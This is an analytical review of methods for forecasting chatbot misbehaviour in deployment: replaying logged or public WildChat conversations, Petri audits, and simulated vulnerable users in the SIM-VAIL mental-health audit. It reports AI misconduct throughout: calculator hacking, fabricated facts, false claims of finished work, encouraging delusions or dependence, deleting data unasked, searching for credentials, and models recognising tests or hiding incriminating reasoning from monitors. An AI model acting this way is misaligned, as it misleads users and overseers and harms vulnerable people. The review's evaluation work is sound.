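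One behaviour in GPT-5.1 is both the method's main success in finding something new and its worst failure in forecasting a rate. When Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations through the model, their automated audit picked out the behaviour, so an audit before the release would have found it. But they already knew about it, and it was relatively common, so they treat the result as only limited evidence that the audit would catch other behaviours.

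The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay environment and the real product, not from out-of-date conversations. That is plausible for a behaviour that depends on a working browser tool, and it suggests that better engineering could reduce such errors. But before a release, there is no real traffic to compare with the forecasts, so nobody can tell which of the 20 categories has an error this large.

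The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or higher, and the audit found none. They based this threshold on the sample size. In 700,000 real conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were at most ten new kinds, the chance that any of them was this common and still appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%.

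This calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases. The sample is large enough that it probably contains the cases, but the audit could still fail to detect them. The only evidence for the assumption is one retrospective success with calculator hacking.

### The preregistration and its corrections

The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, because choosing either after seeing the outcome can make almost any method look good. The registered plan was to measure the real rates between 7 and 21 days after release and compare the forecasts with two alternatives, the previous model's rates and rates converted from stress-test scores.

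The plan also fixed how to score each forecast. If *p* is the forecast rate and a grader labels *K* of *N* real replies, then

$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The score measures how surprising the real count would be to someone who believed the forecast, so lower is better, and on average the true rate scores best. Common misbehaviours largely determine the average across categories. Compared with keeping the old rates, the forecast for fabricated facts, which was off by 2.5×, worsened the method's score considerably more than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was off by 21×. Even without calculator hacking, the other 19 categories together slightly favour the old rates.

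After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Williams and colleagues accurately call these forecasts "outcome-blinded" because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. They had converted stress-test scores into rates incorrectly, and fixing this made the stress test a stronger competitor to replay. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. For each stage, the table gives the probability of a result at least as favourable to replay as the one observed, if replay had no advantage.

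| Version | Against unchanged rates | Against converted stress-test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release (March) | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes still unseen (April) | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The comparison with the stress test uses only nine categories. The researchers took the difference between the two scores in each category, then flipped the signs of these nine differences in all 512 possible combinations. They counted how many combinations favoured replay at least as much as the real differences did. The count was 3 in April and 24 after the corrections. A count of 26 would have raised the p-value above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

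Williams and colleagues say that the final result should not count as confirmatory. In a confirmatory test, researchers must fix the data and the analysis before they know the outcome, because knowing it may lead them to look harder for some errors than for others. This bias is unlikely here, since both of the corrections that Williams and colleagues made hurt their own method. Still, the result is better read as a moderately encouraging comparison of nine categories than as a test that the method passed. Only the March forecasts could have informed the release decision, and they did not clearly beat either alternative.

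The revision in April may have made some forecasts worse. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised forecast was 37 and the observed rate was 63, so the original estimate was closer if the grading stayed the same.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

If a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in public, and a forecast based on the test would then underestimate its failure rate. Replay should reduce this problem because real people wrote the messages.

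To check, Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was ordinary use or an evaluation. The copy classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. For standard evaluations, including mathematics exams, coding tasks and tests of scheming, the rate was between 98.9% and 100%. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for evaluations came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

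The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. On this measure, and on a broader one covering any reasoning about oversight, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

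These results show that replayed conversations do not look like standard tests, as expected, since a replay is a real conversation up to its last reply. They are weaker evidence that a model could not tell a replay from a real conversation, because the copy of GPT-5.2 never had to choose between the two. The researchers did set that harder task in their work on coding agents, where a model had to pick the real ending from a real and a simulated one.

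### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent is a model that carries out programming work by itself, reading files, running commands and sending requests over a network. One task can involve hundreds of steps, and each depends on the state of files and services at that moment. A replay weeks later can't reproduce that state exactly. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets, the same failures the test is meant to forecast.

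Williams and colleagues used another language model to play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes the output that the command would have produced. By itself it was unconvincing, so the researchers gave it four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands that needed no outside access
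- a searchable collection of past commands and their outputs
- permission to read from network services but not to change anything

The test of this method used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The original agent was GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 did the replay. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the shared beginning of a session, followed by the real and simulated endings in random order, and tried to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

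The result partly depends on the judge. The team had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's and the judge's instructions, so the simulator was well adapted to that judge. OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and the new judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 42% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. The new judge was still right only about 58% of the time.

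OpenAI also checked whether the replays gave accurate failure rates, which matters more than whether they ended convincingly. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched those in the real sessions, within the margin of error. The researchers used only sessions for which they could recover the complete code, so these may have been easier to simulate than most.

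### The user cannot react to the new model

Replay stops after the new model writes one reply. The earlier turns come from a conversation with the old model, and the user never sees the new model's reply. This is the main limitation of using replay to measure harm in conversation.

Suppose a user tells the old model that the neighbours are spying on them. The old model suggests talking to someone they trust, and the user drops the subject. A new model might agree with the user instead, and the user might then spend forty more messages building on the idea while the model keeps agreeing. In replay, this difference can produce at most one bad reply, and only if the sample includes the first message. The later prefixes from that conversation are about something else, because the user changed the subject after the old model's answer. The forecast would then be much too low. It could also be too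 high, if the new model handles the first message better than the old one did and so prevents the kind of conversation that is common in the logs.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replay is a single-turn approximation, but say that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. They give no figures for these experiments, which may have missed a real benefit. Continuing a conversation requires new user messages, and an unrealistic simulated user could cancel out any gain from the extra turns. Some failures, such as inventing a search result, take only one reply, but emotional reliance usually develops over many. An average over 20 categories could hide an improvement in the few where conversations tend to escalate.

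The team's analysis of its own errors provides stronger evidence. Real conversations with GPT-5.4 contain its own earlier replies and the users' reactions to them. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from these conversations instead of prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations, and no category's simulated rate changed by more than about 2.5×. So the combined effect of different histories and changing traffic was moderate between these two models. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in many categories, and a new model that was much more agreeable than its predecessor could lead users much further from the logged conversations.

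### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept using the method, but later forecasts have been harder to check. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed conversations with GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI said it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

The forecast for harassment was 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 with the old system and 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the new one. But when OpenAI ran both models through the new system, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the change in how OpenAI measured harassment, and readers comparing the two system cards could easily mistake it for a large improvement in safety.

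For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another rather than with real traffic. An error that makes every model look, say, 30% too safe cancels out when one simulated rate is divided by the other. Besides the 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, OpenAI predicted that bad replies about mental health would fall by about 40%, concealed uncertainty by 10% and false claims of finished work by about 30%. It treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many categories. About one in ten unchanged categories would pass that test, so one or two of the four predicted changes may not be real.

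The simulation itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the median factor error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, which is reassuring only if the new system reproduces this behaviour better than the old one did.

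One later forecast was checked against real use. Replayed coding sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its own employees used the model. This check was less strict than the one for GPT-5.4 because some of the replayed sessions came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

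In the safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour only in internal coding work, not in ChatGPT. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and found 34 serious cases with Astra, against 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a 53% reduction, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

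Two other findings make Astra's lower rate harder to interpret. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI notes that several models produced the original sessions, and it gives more weight to the judge's difficulty in picking out simulated endings. It also found that the reduction remained, at about 57%, among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. The monitor that counts serious cases relies on that reasoning, so some of the reduction could come from misbehaviour it missed.

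The trend continued with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's system card. The reassuring comparison of 5.1% with 5.4% came from GPT-5.2, so evaluators would need to repeat it for each new model before relying on the result.

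## Do public chat logs work when the company's own are closed?

Replay needs a large random sample of recent conversations, and normally only the company that runs a chatbot has one. Academics, safety organisations and government testers cannot read those conversations, and they generally cannot read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to label misaligned behaviour. They can still replay conversations from a public collection with a new model, which works if the collection is similar enough to real traffic.

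*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of automatic detectors for psychological risks in chatbot replies, includes WildChat to approximate ordinary traffic. The researchers examined only replies that the detectors had flagged, so they could not estimate how common the risks are. Outsiders would struggle to check even a careful estimate from WildChat, because companies usually keep both the real rates and the conversations private.

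*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares estimates from WildChat with the real rates, which OpenAI has. Sheahan and Carroll both work at OpenAI and took part in the replay study.

### How close the estimates came

The researchers randomly sampled about 100,000 conversations from the 2023–24 edition of WildChat. Five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each wrote a new final reply to every conversation. A grader based on GPT-5 labelled the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving disallowed content and eight involving misaligned behaviour. The real rates came from at least about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations per model.

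Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish a misbehaviour that occurs in one reply in 100 from one that occurs in one in 100,000, but not to detect most changes between releases. Of the 27 changes in disallowed content that Williams and colleagues list for successive GPT-5 models, only two were larger than fourfold.

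In the WildChat study, the correlation between estimated and real rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for replays of recent company logs on a slightly different set of models and categories. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, even though the study's rates span four orders of magnitude and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

Williams and colleagues compared the two sources and found an average factor error of 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent logs. If a misbehaviour's real rate were 50 per 100,000, an average error would make the estimate either too low or too high, at about 20 or 122 with WildChat and about 29 or 88 with recent logs. These averages cover only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Sheahan and Carroll's results also include o3 and GPT-5, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

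The averages also appear to be geometric, which limits the influence of a single huge error. The published forecasts for GPT-5.4 from recent logs have a geometric mean error of 1.75×, but their ordinary mean error is about 2.6×, mostly because of the 21× error for calculator hacking. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would keep GPT-5.2's real rates gives a geometric mean error of about 1.8×. An outsider who knows the previous model's real rates would therefore probably get better estimates for the next model by reusing those rates than by using WildChat. WildChat is most useful when a company has published no real rates.

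### Which of two models is worse

Comparing models should be easier than estimating rates, because a bias that affects every model equally leaves their order unchanged. In each category, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their real rates and by their WildChat rates. The mean correlation between the two rankings over 18 categories was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For comparison, swapping the first and third of five models gives a correlation of 0.6.

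In the three-model analysis, WildChat correctly predicted the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator using WildChat to choose between two OpenAI models would pick the wrong one more than a third of the time.

Chance accounts for some of these mistakes. GPT-5.4's real rate of unsafe replies about self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so a representative sample of 100,000 would contain three or four cases on average, and the count would typically vary by about half. Larger samples would fix the mistakes if chance were the only cause, but nobody has shown that they do. WildChat may also expose some models' weaknesses better than others'.

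GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as it had in public use, even though the conversations dated from long before the model existed.

### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

OpenAI's graders do not need the model's reasoning to identify disallowed content, so lacking it does not disadvantage an outsider there. Misaligned behaviour, such as fabricating facts, is harder to grade from the reply alone.

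Both studies repeated the WildChat analysis with a grader that had only the information available to an outsider. The table gives the average factor errors for misaligned behaviour.

| Study | Models | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| Sheahan and Carroll | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 | 3.6× | 4.0× |

The loss was modest on average. Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.115), though a test on so few categories could easily miss a real one. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled in the five-model study, which is unsurprising because a confident reply can look the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

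The grader may label different replies even if the average error changes little. Without the reasoning, it could miss some lies and flag some honest mistakes as lies, and these errors would partly cancel in the total. The rate might then be usable even if many individual labels were wrong.

Outside researchers face another difficulty that neither study measured. Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat replies with the same safety systems as the real product, but outsiders usually reach a model through its developer interface, where the product's instructions, tools and filters may be different or absent. Such differences caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's own forecasts for GPT-5.4, so an outsider's estimates would probably be less accurate than those in the table.

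A few outside evaluators are now getting access to models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes an arrangement in which staff of this nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks at OpenAI and can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models. Transluce also expects to see transcripts from training and evaluation runs, but does not mention user conversations.

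### Failures that involve tools and longer tasks

WildChat did much worse on six of the eight kinds of misaligned behaviour: fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting finished work and promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the other two. They consider these six the most relevant to agentic use, where a model works through a task with tools.

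Sheahan and Carroll call that figure a comparison of "raw" errors without defining the term, and it cannot be a ratio of the average errors in the table. If six of the eight categories had errors 37 times as large as the other two, the average over all eight would be far above 3.6×. A separate statistical score also showed significantly larger errors for the six categories, so the weakness is real, but its size is unclear.

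The weakness affects a large share of the misbehaviour that OpenAI measured. The four most common kinds in GPT-5.4's real traffic, each above 200 per 100,000 replies, all belong to this group. An outsider using WildChat would therefore get the least reliable estimates for the most common failures.

The likely cause is that the old conversations rarely give a model the chance to fail in these ways. About 67% of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and few involved tools or multi-step work. The comparison also used only ChatGPT traffic. Coding agents use tools far more, and neither study tested whether WildChat predicts anything about them.

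### Ranking models from different companies

A public collection of chats lets anyone give the same ordinary requests to competing models, which no company can do with another's private logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories, because companies have different rules about what a chatbot may write.

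They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, a researcher writes a short scenario, and a language model called the auditor runs it with the model under test, simulating the users and the results of any tools. Another model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, power-seeking and encouragement of delusions.

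Petri is a stress test, so it gives a ranking but doesn't estimate how often behaviours occur in deployment. The version in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses 181 scenarios, two auditors and judges from three companies. Anthropic explains that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another, because their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that could provoke each behaviour.

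The Petri ranking came from a chart in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Anthropic. Leike calls automated audits of this kind "very imperfect" but the best measure of alignment so far. Some points on the chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to identify those models.

Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. Both rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Moving one model two places in one of two otherwise identical rankings would produce exactly these figures.

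Such close agreement is surprising, because a Petri scenario might put the model in charge of a shopping assistant on the dark web, while 3% of the WildChat sample was only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not know which is right. Models that behave badly in ordinary conversation may also behave badly when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat would give some warning of dangerous behaviour. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement about what to refuse, which would mean that both methods measure general quality.

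The WildChat score must mostly reflect ordinary faults, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies would appear about once per model, too seldom to affect the ranking. Researchers could check whether the same is true of Petri by comparing the WildChat ranking with each of Petri's measures separately. Those measures can rank models differently. In Anthropic's first published results, Claude Opus 3 was one of the two worst models for encouraging delusions, but it was not among the four worst for misaligned behaviour overall. The overall ranking could therefore mislead an evaluator concerned with vulnerable users, even if two methods agree on it.

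Release dates may also explain much of the agreement. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025. If newer models do better on almost any test, two tests that measure different things will still rank old and new models similarly. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative.

An OpenAI judge might also favour OpenAI models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They repeated the grading with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same order, with only five of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is another OpenAI model and could share the bias. The agreement with Petri is better evidence that favouritism did not greatly change the order, since Anthropic built that tool. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, has since taken over Petri's development, a change Anthropic says will help keep it independent of any AI company.

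None of this tests whether WildChat predicts real failure rates for other companies' models. The 0.973 correlation is between two sets of test scores. When the researchers compared WildChat with real use category by category, the rank correlation was only 0.57.

### Why old conversations predict anything

Sheahan and Carroll saw little reason to expect public chat logs to work. People who agree to publish their conversations may avoid sensitive subjects, and the way people use chatbots has changed since 2023.

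One plausible explanation is that many failures depend more on the model than on the age of the request. People still ask for stories, advice and help with essays, as they did in 2023, and the grader labels the new model's reply. OpenAI's earlier experiment partly supports this, since GPT-5.4's simulated rates changed only moderately when it answered newer messages. But those messages were only months newer, so the result is weaker evidence about a gap of two or three years.

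Recent logs are also a less stable standard than they might seem. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to the product's instructions. Still, if real rates move this much within weeks, even a perfect sample of last month's traffic would produce errors, so WildChat's disadvantage is smaller than its age suggests.

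### Newer collections and other companies

WildChat-4.8M is the later edition of WildChat, but its public release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes. This probably removes many of the requests that lead to disallowed content, so rates estimated from this release would tend to be too low.

Repeated prompts in WildChat's later traffic are another problem. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M share their first 500 characters exactly with at least 99 others. The ten most common openings account for over 15% of the collection, and the most common is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat. If one such prompt made up 1.5% of a sample and led to a bad reply 1% of the time, it would add 15 cases per 100,000, which is about GPT-5.4's entire real rate for violent wrongdoing.

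*sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, is more recent and keeps toxic output. Its makers were updating it weekly as of September 2026. But it contains only conversations that people chose to share by public link, so it probably overrepresents remarkable exchanges, as forum posts do. Sheahan and Carroll's results for WildChat are not evidence that this collection would predict real rates equally well.

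The results may not apply to other companies' chatbots either. Williams and colleagues point out that WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations and may predict OpenAI's models better than anyone else's. Its mix of requests could be especially wrong for Claude, which is used heavily for software development, or for a companionship app. Other companies could check this by replaying WildChat through their own models and publishing the ratio of the estimated rate to the real one in each category, without releasing any user's messages.

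## How are simulated users built, and how are they used to test for harm?

Replaying conversations from a company's logs or from WildChat doesn't show how the user would react to the new model's reply. A simulated user can supply that reaction, which matters most for harms that develop over many messages.

Simulation also helps when logs don't exist or can't be shared. A company about to launch its first chatbot has no logs of its own, and companies that do have logs usually can't give them to outside testers. Researchers can publish a simulated user's instructions for anyone to rerun. Simulation also allows tests that would be unethical to run on people, such as sending a person in a manic episode to nine chatbots to find out which ones encourage the person to stop sleeping. Psychologists can play such patients, but *SimAI* (2026), a study that uses simulated users to test for chatbot-related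 psychosis, points out that experts would have to act out every conversation themselves.

### The parts of a simulated user

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for testing AI agents on simulated users. In one scenario, an AI agent manages a house, smoke appears in the kitchen, and the user's goal is to convince the agent that there is no fire. The user also has a persona, with a name, demographic details and a personality.

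The agent doesn't see the goal or the persona, and the simulated user doesn't see the agent's tools. Only the grader has the checklist of good and bad outcomes, such as keeping the house undamaged or calling the fire brigade unnecessarily. This keeps the test fair, because a real chatbot can't look up whether a person asking for diet advice has an eating disorder and has to work it out from what they write.

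The simulated user then writes one message at a time. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, express this as drawing each message from a probability distribution:

$$u_t \sim P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi)$$

Here *u* is the user's message at turn *t*, *C* is the conversation up to that point, and Ψ is all the information the simulator has about the user. Ψ can be empty, which gives an average user, or it can be a list of traits, the name of a known person or character, or one individual's entire chat history. Most harm audits use a list of traits and a goal. The formula covers a single user, so an evaluator simulating a population also has to decide how many users get each Ψ.

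Finally, the evaluator has to decide when the conversation ends. They can set a maximum number of turns, let the simulated user leave when satisfied, or stop as soon as the chatbot fails. Longer conversations give the chatbot more chances to fail, so this choice affects the result. Most WildChat conversations are much shorter than ten turns, so a simulation that always runs for ten could overestimate the failure rate per conversation even if every message were realistic.

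### Why a helpful model makes an odd user

The easiest way to build a simulated user is to tell an ordinary assistant, such as GPT-4o, to pretend to be a user. But its developers trained it to write complete, clear and cooperative answers, while real users leave out details, phrase things confusingly, change their minds and stop typing when they have what they need.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that assistant models still behave like assistants when told to act as users. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time. It also rarely ended conversations where the real user had, scoring 1.4 on a scale where 100 means matching every real ending with no false ones. Larger assistants were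 not consistently better at playing users. The researchers tested models from 2024, so current assistants may do better.

Their alternative, UserLM-8b, learned from real users' messages. The researchers took about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, without the details. They then trained a small model to predict each user message from the summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to end each conversation with a marker that means the user has left. The summaries let researchers steer the simulator towards a particular task, but they had to be vague because a simulator given full details repeats them.

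The researchers built UserLM-8b from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Starting from an assactant model gave worse predictions of what users wrote. UserLM-8b scored 63.5 on ending conversations and tried to answer its own question only about 6% of the time.

The choice of simulator can change a test result considerably. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, solved 74.6% of a set of maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. That is plausible, but no people did the same tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also often invented requirements, such as a particular name for a function, which may have caused some of the extra failures.

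In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that imitating people's wording is the wrong aim, because the same person might express disagreement by writing "bad idea" one day and by being sarcastic the next. Their model first describes what the user probably believes, wants, feels and values, what position the user takes, and how they tend to communicate, then writes a message that fits. During training, a second language model compares these descriptions with what the real user wrote and rewards the accurate ones.

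HumanLM did better than the alternatives on all six of the researchers' datasets, which include news comments, book reviews and chatbot conversations. It scored 6.1 out of 100 on the chatbot conversations for matching the main points of the real user's next message, and UserLM-8b scored 2.5. A simulator with low scores might still produce the right mix of messages across many users, which is what estimating a harm rate requires, even if it can't predict what a particular person would write next. But these scores don't show that either model produces that mix.

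Neither model is easy to use for testing harm to vulnerable people. UserLM-8b accepts a goal but no persona, and it represents WildChat's general users, a disproportionate number of whom are programmers. HumanLM can use personal profiles, but the researchers had none for the chatbot conversations because WildChat does not reliably identify its users. A researcher who needs to simulate a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) seeking reassurance will probably prompt an assistant model to play that user, even though it behaves oddly in that role.

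### SIM-VAIL's thirty vulnerable users

The most thorough audit of this kind is SIM-VAIL, by researchers at University College London, Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The six intents are:

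- confirmation of a distorted belief
- permission for or help with a risky action
- reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- emotional dependence on the chatbot
- agreement that symptoms are nothing serious
- admiration for an extreme mental state

Each of the 30 combinations is a profile, and the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) contains the instructions for all of them. For instance, the user with OCD who seeks reassurance asks for certainty that a feared event won't happen, and asks again whenever doubt returns. Repeated reassurance reinforces the disorder, so a chatbot that provides it every time would get a bad score. All 30 users must stay in character, steer towards their goal without stating it, and never ask for explicit methods of self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot can't pass simply by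 refusing forbidden requests.

The researchers ran the audit with Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the users. They told it to choose messages that fitted the profile and were likely to make the chatbot fail. They ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. The median length was eight turns.

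Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental-health risk, including reinforcement of distorted beliefs, inadequate responses to self-harm, encouragement of dependence, and stigma. Most of the results below use an overall score for "concerning behavior", where 1 means none and 10 means clearly harmful.

Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. The chatbots behaved worst when the user's intent was admiration for extreme states, dependence or risky actions. The combination of condition and intent also mattered. The chatbots generally did well with users who had OCD, but less well when those users wanted to depend on them or asked for help with risky plans, which for this profile meant making rituals more efficient.

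As a check, the researchers gave the same six intents to simulated users in good mental health. The scores were significantly lower, so pushy questions alone do not explain the results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was talking to a copy of itself, and when the researchers had GPT-5 play the users and grade the conversations instead, Claude's score rose to 1.9. They conclude that a shared developer does not explain Claude's lead. But they compared the new score with the other chatbots' scores from the original audit. Running all nine with GPT-5 in both roles would be a fairer test.

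### Whether risk builds up over a conversation

Weilnhammer and colleagues also graded each of the 6,329 turns separately. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some got worse gradually, some went wrong almost immediately, and some recovered after a bad start.

In at least 518 of the 810 conversations (64%), the chatbot wrote a reply that scored 7 or higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had two such conversations out of 90, but it also graded the individual turns, including its own.

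The researchers attribute the rise to a loop in which the chatbot's supportive replies strengthen the user's symptoms, and the user's next message draws out a worse reply. In the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer doubted this explanation because a chatbot that gets worse over time, whatever the user writes, would produce the same data. In response, the researchers went back to the first reply scoring 7 or higher in each conversation and changed one message.

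In one experiment, researchers replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version, and the chatbot's reply improved greatly, so the chatbot was responding to the user. In another, they replaced the bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The improvement was lasting but small: on a ten-point scale where lower is better, the chatbot's next five replies scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than in the original conversation.

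The evidence that the chatbot's replies affect the user's behaviour is much weaker. The simulated users became only slightly less forceful after a safer reply. The researchers point out that this is hard to interpret, because the simulated users were instructed to keep pressing. Those instructions may also explain part of the rise in scores. A real person might calm down after a sensible reply, lose interest or end the conversation. SIM-VAIL therefore provides good evidence that many chatbots give way when a vulnerable user keeps pressing them, but little evidence about how often vulnerable users do so.

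### The doctors and the reviewers

Three psychiatrists among the authors wrote the 30 profiles. One of them also graded a third of the conversations, and his results were close to the automatic grader's. The reviewers and the journal's editors wanted more independent checks, so the researchers recruited 27 doctors from the UK and the US.

The doctors graded 375 exchanges, each a single user message and the chatbot's reply, without knowing the profile, which chatbot had replied, or the automatic score. They judged most of the user messages believable. Their safety scores correlated with the automatic scores at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors grading the same exchange.

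Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automatic grader is at least as reliable as a single clinician. That seems right, but the doctors agreed with each other so little that this is an easy standard to meet. Also, none of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Scores averaged over many conversations are more trustworthy than the score of any one exchange.

The reviewers' other objections mostly concern how far the simulation resembles real use:

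- **Length.** Ten turns is short, since some people in recent tragedies exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. The researchers continued the conversations that had stopped early until they reached ten turns, and the average score rose by only 0.23 points. This shows that stopping early did little harm, but reveals nothing about the hundredth turn.
- **Uniform patients.** Each profile contains textbook features of a condition, while real symptoms vary with culture, education, age and much else. The researchers agreed and added this to the study's limitations.
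- **The product.** They reached the chatbots through developer interfaces, without the memory, instructions and safety filters of the public versions. These could make real replies either safer or, if the chatbot remembers and repeats a user's delusions, more harmful.
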